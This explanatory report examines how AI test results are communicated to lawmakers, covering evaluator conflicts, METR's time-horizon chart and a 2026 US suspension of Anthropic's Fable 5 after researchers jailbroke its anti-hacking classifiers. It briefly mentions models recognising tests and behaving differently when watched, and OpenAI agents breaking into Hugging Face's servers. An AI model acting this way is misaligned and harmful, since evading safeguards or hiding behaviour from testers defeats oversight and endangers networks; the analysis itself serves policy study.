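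Evaluators have their own interests because they need funding and access to developers' models. Many prominent evaluators get money from the same sources as policy groups that campaign for laws based on evaluations. Leicht writes that those groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support. He proposes that for-profit companies run the tests and that governments and civil society groups with no stake in that business decide which tests to order.

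Shared funding does not make a measurement wrong, and other testers can check a result if they have access to the model. Leicht accepts that safety-minded donors paid for tests that the commercial market would not have supported. His proposal would still leave evaluators dependent on developers for access to models. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may fear losing access to its next model, whoever pays for the test.

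Leicht calls his third problem the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. A typical result is that a model did something dangerous under particular conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model did, while sceptics focus on the conditions and reply that the testers told the model to do it. Politicians can therefore cite the same test for opposite purposes. Leicht recommends more propensity tests, in which nobody asks the model to misbehave, and more attention to how much harm a model would add in practice.

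His advice on propensity tests has become harder to follow as models have become better at recognising tests. A sceptic can now dismiss bad behaviour by saying the model thought the people in the test weren't real, and a worried reader can dismiss good behaviour by saying the model knew the testers were watching. Agreeing before a test which conditions would count would leave both sides less room to choose an interpretation afterwards.

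Leicht also worries that people are learning to ignore evaluations. When he wrote, no country required a model to achieve particular test results before release, and developers often published worrying results alongside models they released anyway. He argues that if those results showed a serious present danger, the evaluators should have called for the release to stop. If they showed only a worrying trend, presenting them dramatically would make people less likely to believe a later warning. He wants each evaluation to lead to a recommendation, from no release to release without limits, and a statement of whether the danger lies in this model or in future ones.

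Developers no longer always release their strongest models to everyone, as Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos show. There is also a good objection to having testers recommend whether to release a model, because they would have to weigh its benefits against its risks, which is partly a political judgement. Leicht recognises this and suggests that someone else could make the recommendation. Testers could more easily say whether a result concerns the present model or a trend, which would help legislators avoid stating forecasts as facts.

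### When people call a test a standard

A company can gain authority just from how people describe its tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards. A technical standard is a way of doing something that experts settle by consensus, often through a recognised body. In other fields, people usually agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, a company or research group often produces the evaluation before anyone has agreed what a good result would be.

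Treating such a test as a standard gives it the authority of a standard-setting process that never took place, and makes the people who wrote it look like experts on whatever it covers. OpenAI, for instance, has described itself as "leading the way in safety" and cited its work on child safety, bias and elections. All three involve moral and political choices that a technical evaluation cannot settle.

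Abdu and Jacobs think companies can also use the comparison to delay regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for postponing rules and keeping industry experts at the centre of policy. But Amodei was right about the state of testing, and he said the funding was needed to make "a testing and auditing regime" effective, so his testimony can just as easily be read as support for regulation that works.

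Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on statements by companies and governments. These show how people talk about evaluations, but not whether any legislator trusted a test more because somebody called it a standard. They concede that real standards have similar faults. Companies have used standards for marketing and to make it harder for competitors to enter a market. Since about the 1980s, groups of private firms have written some standards faster by leaving out other interested parties.

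Abdu and Jacobs propose that experts on the relevant harms and representatives of the public agree on standards before anyone designs the tests. This would take time, and a coding benchmark can lose its value within months. Legislators who cannot wait for a consensus can still ask who chose the test and who decided what counts as passing.

### The measurement trap

Even a test that everyone has agreed on may stop working once companies have a reason to do well on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this the "measurement trap", in which people start aiming for a high score and the score stops being a reliable guide to what it was meant to track. The economist Charles Goodhart described the effect in 1975. Schools judged by exam results teach to the exam, and programmers judged by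 lines of code write long, repetitive programs.

Gasser and colleagues argue that the trap is worse in AI because models can adapt to a test without a person working out how to cheat. In an ordinary test the model's weights stay fixed, so they overstate the case when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is running. Adaptation happens when a developer trains the next version. The danger remains because developers train models to get high scores.

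They compare AI oversight to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. Engineers had checked the mirror, but their measuring instrument was faulty and they had no effective independent check. Gasser and colleagues want regulators to guard against the same mistake in three ways:

- *Review the measures themselves.* Regulators should regularly ask whether a test still tracks the harm it was meant to track. Each major evaluation framework should expire unless somebody has checked it again.
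- *Use several measures.* A model can become safer in one respect and worse in another, and a single combined score hides this.
- *Learn from failures.* When a benchmark stops working, regulators should find out why before they replace it. Warning signs include sudden saturation and scores that rise without any improvement in real use.

Gasser and colleagues accept that better benchmarks are necessary and that measurement is still useful, but they expect every measure to decay eventually. A critic could reply that better tests solve much of the problem, because testers can keep questions private and replace them often, and a benchmark can be useful for a year or two. Using several measures also makes it easier for politicians to pick the one that suits them, unless the rules specify in advance how to weigh them. According to the essay, no existing institution can yet carry out the reviews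 properly, so the proposal would increase the need for independent experts in government.

### Disagreements that better understanding would not settle

Lawmakers may understand a test well enough and still disagree about what to do. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican local officials had similar expectations of most of AI's risks and benefits, but that Democrats consistently favoured regulation more. Lawmakers also disagree about which level of government should make the rules, which no evaluation can settle. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a poll of 40 state legislators in which 73% of the Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of the Republicans.

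Politicians also tend to interpret evidence to fit what they already believe. Baekgaard et al., in *The role of evidence in politics*, ran experiments with 954 Danish politicians. In one, each politician saw one, three or five pieces of information about how well a public and a private provider had rehabilitated patients after surgery. All of it favoured the same provider. According to Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, the extra evidence strengthened the politicians' existing attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to overcome their ideology. Christensen and Moynihan's *Motivated reasoning and policy information* found that politicians who had to justify their judgements relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the data.

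Other research is more encouraging. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which 232 elected local officials in the United States read strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control. Strong evidence raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. The results may differ partly because the American officials read summaries of research, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret figures themselves. If so, the presentation of an AI test result could matter as much as the result.

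Technical doubts and political disagreements can also affect the same bill. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered rules for software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. According to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*, the first version of the bill required proof that the software was "free of bias", which amounted to requiring an evaluation. Some opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, and there were also doubts about whether anyone could carry out the evaluation. The sponsor agreed to drop the requirement but keep public access to information about the software, and the bill passed unanimously.

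The same researchers surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's expertise in AI. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the gap suggests that legislators disagree along party lines about whether the government should build the capacity to understand tests, perhaps because some associate it with a larger government.

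The surveys show that values and costs explain part of the disagreement over AI policy, but they do not show that lawmakers understand evaluations. Researchers could separate disagreement over values and costs from misunderstanding of evaluations by giving two groups of legislators the same test result, but telling only one group the test conditions. If the legislators who learned that Mythos Preview had attacked an undefended network drew a different conclusion about what it could do, then leaving out the conditions would have misled the other group. If legislators agreed about what the model could do but still wanted different laws, explaining the test better would not resolve their disagreement.

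## How technical teams explain test results to policymakers

Few policymakers read system cards or test logs. Most learn about AI evaluations from expert reviews, government reports, introductory guides, demonstrations, testimony, and charts that convert test scores into everyday units, such as hours of work. Each of these makes the evidence easier to follow by leaving some of it out, and readers make different mistakes depending on what is missing.

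### Expert reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared account of what researchers know. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content.

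The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This lets governments bargain over the wording but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. The AI report avoids this bargaining, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say it never agreed to it.

Bengio and colleagues' report makes no specific policy recommendations. Countries with very different approaches to regulation can therefore use the same evidence, but their officials have to decide for themselves what to do about it. For example, the report considers that AI progress could level off by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Ministers could accurately quote the first possibility to justify waiting, or the third to justify emergency powers. Readers may also mistake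 the lack of a recommendation for a finding that nobody needs to act. Leicht's proposal that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation would make selective quotation harder, but a report that told governments what to do would probably lose the support of some of them.

Officials who don't have time for the full report can read its summaries for policymakers. These are useful for broad findings, such as how poorly tests predict real use, but are a poor source on what the newest model can do because developers keep releasing models after the report is published. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after the 2026 edition came out.

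### Reports and briefings from government institutes

A government institute can report on a single model much faster. The UK AI Security Institute published its results and test conditions for Mythos Preview in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. Reports like this are probably the best public source for an aide who wants to know what a particular model did and under what conditions.

The institute's report on Mythos Preview describes how the model did on particular tests. The institute is not a regulator and does not decide whether the model is safe enough to release, but readers may take such a report as official approval or an official warning because a government body wrote it.

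In a private briefing, officials can ask the testers what they meant, and the testers can describe details that would be dangerous to publish. But nobody outside the room can correct a mistake, and two officials may leave with different accounts of the same result. These drawbacks matter more in the United States now that CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* calls for better ways to communicate results to different audiences, including businesses that use AI and people it affects, without revealing proprietary information. It suggests learning from assurance in financial services, where outsiders already check companies' claims, but does not propose a format.

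### Primers

*Benchmarks 101*, a 2025 guide by Aspen Digital, teaches journalists, educators and policymakers how to read test results in general. It suggests asking three questions about a benchmark: what it measures; who made it, how and why; and what its limits are. The first two questions in the Stanford HAI brief, about the claim and the test, are similar.

The primer's most practical advice is to look at sample questions. Two benchmarks may both be called chemistry tests, though one tests whether a model can predict how chemicals behave and the other is a questionnaire about laboratory safety. A reader can see this difference in the sample questions without technical training.

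It also describes three ways benchmarks go wrong. The data may be faulty. Researchers found that about 30% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions, were wrong or unsupported. The test may also be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to assess. Many skin-cancer models score highly on a widely used collection of images, but popular models performed much worse on darker skin when researchers tested them on a benchmark that separates results by skin tone. Finally, people may misinterpret a good result. Aspen Digital suggests that early benchmark scores in radiology may have discouraged people from entering the field, worsening a shortage of radiologists.

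Most of these examples warn against overrating a model. A reader who learns only that lesson may dismiss a dangerous result as "just a benchmark". The primer is also less helpful for tests in which a model uses tools over many hours, because it describes benchmarks as sets of prompts and expected answers. Its readers would know to ask for a sample question but might not think to ask how many tokens the model could use. The primer also places red-teaming after deployment, though testers do it before release too.

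### Demonstrations and testimony

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Everyone in the room could immediately understand that AI could imitate a senator.

A genuine demonstration proves that something is possible, just as a single success in a test does. But it does not show the audience how often the software succeeds, how many attempts the presenter discarded, or how much help the software needed.

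Demonstrations can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten attempts at the UK institute's simulated attack, so a single live run in front of a committee would probably have failed. Members might then have concluded that the model could not carry out the attack. Playing a recording of a successful run would avoid this but hide the seven failures, so it would be better to also tell the committee how many attempts there were.

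Testimony lets a witness explain test results and lets legislators ask questions. In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI could already help with some steps in making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He added that extrapolating from current models suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing steps within two to three years. He kept the finding and the forecast separate, but anyone who quotes only the forecast can easily make it sound like a claim about 2023 models. Witnesses can make this less likely by putting the date and the word "forecast" in the same sentence as the prediction.

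### METR's time horizon

A score of 74% means little to someone who has never seen the test. The non-profit evaluator METR therefore converts scores into a familiar measure, the time a person needs to do the same task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, METR's method predicts that it will complete half of the tasks that take a person one hour. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber estimates use the same idea with an 80% success rate.

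METR's chart of time horizons has become one of the most influential in AI policy. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, so officials may see it in that report without visiting METR's website.

#### How METR calculates it

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

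P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

If a model has a time horizon of eight hours and β is 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, but a 98% chance only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes. METR pointed out in January 2026 that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

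The 10-minute figure comes from the shape of the curve and would be hard to check. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

Success rates also vary a lot between tasks, which "half the time" doesn't show. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those and not assign it the others.

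#### The latest figures and their margins of error

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

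A figure like "a week" is a rough estimate, judging by the margins of error on earlier figures. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 hours to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

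The intervals are widest for the best models because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and few of its tasks were hard enough for the best models to fail. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

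METR says the mix of tasks alone often shifts a result by a factor of two in either direction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

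The trend is much more reliable than any single figure. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. This is because a mistake that makes every task look twice as long as it is would double every model's time horizon without changing the growth rate, though a mistake that affects only the long tasks would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had made one such mistake by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

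An official can use the chart as evidence that models are completing much longer tasks than they did a year ago. But it is a poor basis for ranking two models with similar time horizons, or for setting a legal threshold such as "40 hours", because the interval for one model can stretch from 5 to 66 hours.

#### "A week of work"

Readers of Faisal's headline, that AI can "finish a week's worth of human work", may think a manager could give the model an employee's job on Monday and collect the results on Friday. This is the most common misreading, and METR rejects it for several reasons.

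The time horizon measures how hard a task is. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed were new to each task, and an employee who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks in METR's earlier set were also tidier than most jobs. They were self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software could check, and none required the model to work with a colleague. Anyone who says a model has a "three-year time horizon" therefore has to say whether it would get a manager's feedback along the way, and that can't be determined from METR's tasks.

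The figure also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, time horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model had to use a computer by looking at the screen. These results are from older models, but METR still expects large differences between fields.

Recent tests of real work support its caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI staff do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

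Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at an 80% success rate are about 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours. However, he estimated what METR would have found from the models' scores on another index, rather than using METR's own measurements of the same models, and that adds error. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the difference means. The least controversial conclusion is that a time horizon measured on one kind of work does not carry over to another.

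Officials can also underestimate the models if they hear that no model met an employee standard and conclude that AI cannot do useful work. On METR's evaluation-design task, the best result a year ago was "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

#### "Twice as good"

METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete, which it calls the time horizon, was doubling roughly every seven months. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described this finding as AI getting "twice as good". METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

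The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore increase its time horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 minutes with a small improvement, but needed a much larger one for the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours.

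### Words and numbers for uncertainty

A margin of error helps only if readers understand it, and many reports use words instead. The IPCC, for example, uses "very likely" for anything with a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that the Americans they surveyed consistently took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Interpretations also varied widely, partly according to people's political ideology and views on climate change.

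In 2014, Budescu and other colleagues published a repeat of the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. In both studies, people came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words, as in "very likely (more than 90%)".

Technical teams sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear looking unsure of their work. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range.

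AI reports have the problem Budescu found, that readers interpret the same probability words differently. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", a reader could have read this as a change from one in a million to one in 10,000, or from 1% to 5%. Even a rough numerical range would have narrowed the possible interpretations.

The remedy may not work fully for AI tests. A margin of error accounts for chance, but the greatest doubt about an AI test is often whether it resembles real use, and testers may have no sound way to quantify that doubt. A plain sentence about what the test left out would be better than a made-up probability. The participants in the experiments were also members of the public, and officials may interpret results differently, especially if they have staff to help them.

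### A worked example

The UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of Mythos Preview is a good finding to practise on, because the institute reported the conditions so clearly. A cautious technical team might summarise it like this:

> Preliminary results in a simulated environment suggest that some advanced models may have significant cyber capabilities under certain conditions. These results may not hold in other settings.

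Every word is defensible, but an official can do nothing with it. It does not name the model or the attack, and the same two sentences would fit almost any cyber test of the past three years. A team that wants attention might write this instead:

> AI can now take over company networks without human help. It can do in one attempt what takes an expert 20 hours, and no business is safe.

This version is easy to remember and to repeat at a hearing. But it turns one model into "AI" and a simulated network without defenders into every business. It also leaves out the seven failures. A better paragraph would be longer:

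> Claude Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once it has access to that network. The UK AI Security Institute gave it ten attempts at a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it completed three. There is little doubt that it has this ability, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate in this simulation could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it does not show whether the model could beat a well-defended network. The model failed a second test, on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so whether it can attack such equipment is still unknown. The threat would be more serious if the model succeeded against active defenders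 or on the industrial test, and less serious if it repeatedly failed against ordinary company defences despite having plenty of computing time.

Three successes in ten independent attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. Because the interval is so wide, an official should not repeat "30%" as if it were the model's success rate.

The most important choice is to state the test conditions in the first sentence, because somebody will shorten the paragraph, as the aide did in the water-treatment example. A reader who sees only that sentence will still learn that the network was small and weakly defended and that the model already had access to it.

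A longer written explanation may not work better in practice. Nobody appears to have tested whether a written explanation, a demonstration or a chart gives legislators the most accurate picture. Researchers could show each one to a different group of congressional staff, then ask whether the model can attack a well-defended network. The correct answer is that the test does not show whether it can.

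An official can learn from the last two sentences of the better version which later results should change the advice. One such result came in May, when a newer version of Mythos completed the industrial test, and an official who had kept the paragraph would have known which sentence was out of date.

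## How the US government acted on test results in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards meant to keep people from using Fable for hacking. Anthropic and the government both accepted this finding but disagreed about how much it mattered, and almost nobody else could examine the evidence.

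### The executive order of 2 June

The government had only just begun to build a milder system for dealing with powerful models. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave three bodies 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks).

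They had to build the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term or give the threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

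Keeping a cyber benchmark secret prevents its questions from ending up in training data and avoids telling foreign governments which attacks worry American agencies most. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

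The order's section on reviewing models states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. However, agencies kept the powers they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but anyone could use Fable 5. Fable's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well.

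The government knew about Fable before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute among those who had together spent thousands of hours helping the company attack the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

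When Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards, Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, according to two sources familiar with Amazon (Fortune, 2026), but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

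Accounts of the next day differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

Digital Today describes three calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about six senior officials. Amodei argued that the bypass was limited and not a serious danger. The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and decided that the evidence was sufficient. According to Fortune, David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused.

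The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

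### A narrow flaw or a general one

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and it can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a wide range of them. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable and that the government had described only a narrow one. The company had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable. It relied on several layers of defence, including monitoring to catch people who got past the classifiers. From its point of view, the Amazon finding was a minor failure of a kind it had predicted.

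The government has said much less about its technical reasoning. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. That is a reason to worry about the underlying model, but it does not explain why Amazon's finding made the worry greater. The jailbreak would increase the danger only if it gave such users abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

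Officials could reasonably have inferred more from the finding than Anthropic did. Amazon's researchers established only a minimum for what the technique could get from Fable, and a foreign intelligence service might have taken it further. If one team had found a weakness by the third day, others might soon find worse ones.

Anthropic responded that because its classifiers blocked many harmless requests, someone could get past them and still reach only harmless material. The company says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work.

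Testers could have helped settle the matter by trying the same technique on tasks that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can do, with plenty of attempts and computing time. If Fable had completed those tasks, the flaw would have been serious. If it had repeatedly been blocked, Anthropic's description of the flaw as narrow would have been much more convincing. Neither Anthropic nor the government has publicly described such a test.

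The order also covered Mythos 5, although the finding was about Fable's safeguards. A weakness in those safeguards is not evidence that Anthropic had given Mythos to the wrong organisations. Restricting both models makes more sense if the government mainly feared that foreign users would get access to the underlying model, which is the reason Lutnick gave.

### What other tools could already do

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

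Many security experts agreed that Fable added little. In an open letter to the government on 14 June, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. More than 125 people had signed by 16 June. The signatories also pointed out that Kimi, an open-source model, had similar abilities. Withdrawing Fable could not stop a foreign intelligence service from using a Chinese model.

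The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not alarming in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because the tasks were too easy to reveal differences between the models, as in a saturated benchmark. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in getting Fable back on sale.

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It did not mention the code for exploiting one of them until 30 June. The omission may not change the conclusion, since the other models could write the same code. But finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are different abilities, and an official who later learned of the code could reasonably have felt that Anthropic had played down the finding.

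Anthropic took the comparison to mean that Fable should return. Somebody with Jassy's reported concerns could accept the same comparison and conclude that GPT-5.5 and the other models needed more scrutiny too.

### Who could check the evidence

Amazon's paper was not public, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings but did not publicly explain its conclusion. It is unclear how many of the experts who signed the open letter had read the paper, so their signatures are better evidence about what such models can do in general than about this jailbreak.

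At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler whether Jassy had raised concerns before the order. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls. He would not confirm that Jassy had. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

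His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before the order and those it had afterwards, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view before 12 June, the government would need to explain why it restricted the model anyway. If CAISI tested the safeguards only after that date, the order must have been based on something else, perhaps the NSA's review. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because strong safeguards can still fail. A published report from CAISI could have cleared this up, but in June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports.

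OpenAI handled sensitive evidence more openly that summer. On 26 August it published a 37-page report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against four federal agencies, contrasts this openness with the government's secrecy. The government could have shown Amazon's paper to a few outside experts without publishing the jailbreak.

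### The argument over acting quickly

The government had a serious case for acting quickly. By Anthropic's account, the model underneath Fable was extraordinarily good at hacking, and somebody had just got past the safeguards that kept the public from using that ability. Careful testing could have taken weeks, time that attackers could have used. The government could reverse a suspension, as it did 18 days later, but the damage from a major cyberattack may be permanent. Officials also had reason not to rely only on the judgement of a company that had a new product on the market and had confidentially filed to go public.

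Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not follow a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

How far that warning holds depends on the rule the government had in mind. A rule against any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every model, but one that applied only to models with hacking abilities as strong as those of Mythos 5 would affect far fewer. The government did not publish a rule, so other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk.

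The suspension also deprived security teams of a tool for finding flaws, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the suspension hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. Because a delay keeps a tool from both attackers and defenders, its net effect depends on how much each side would have gained from the tool.

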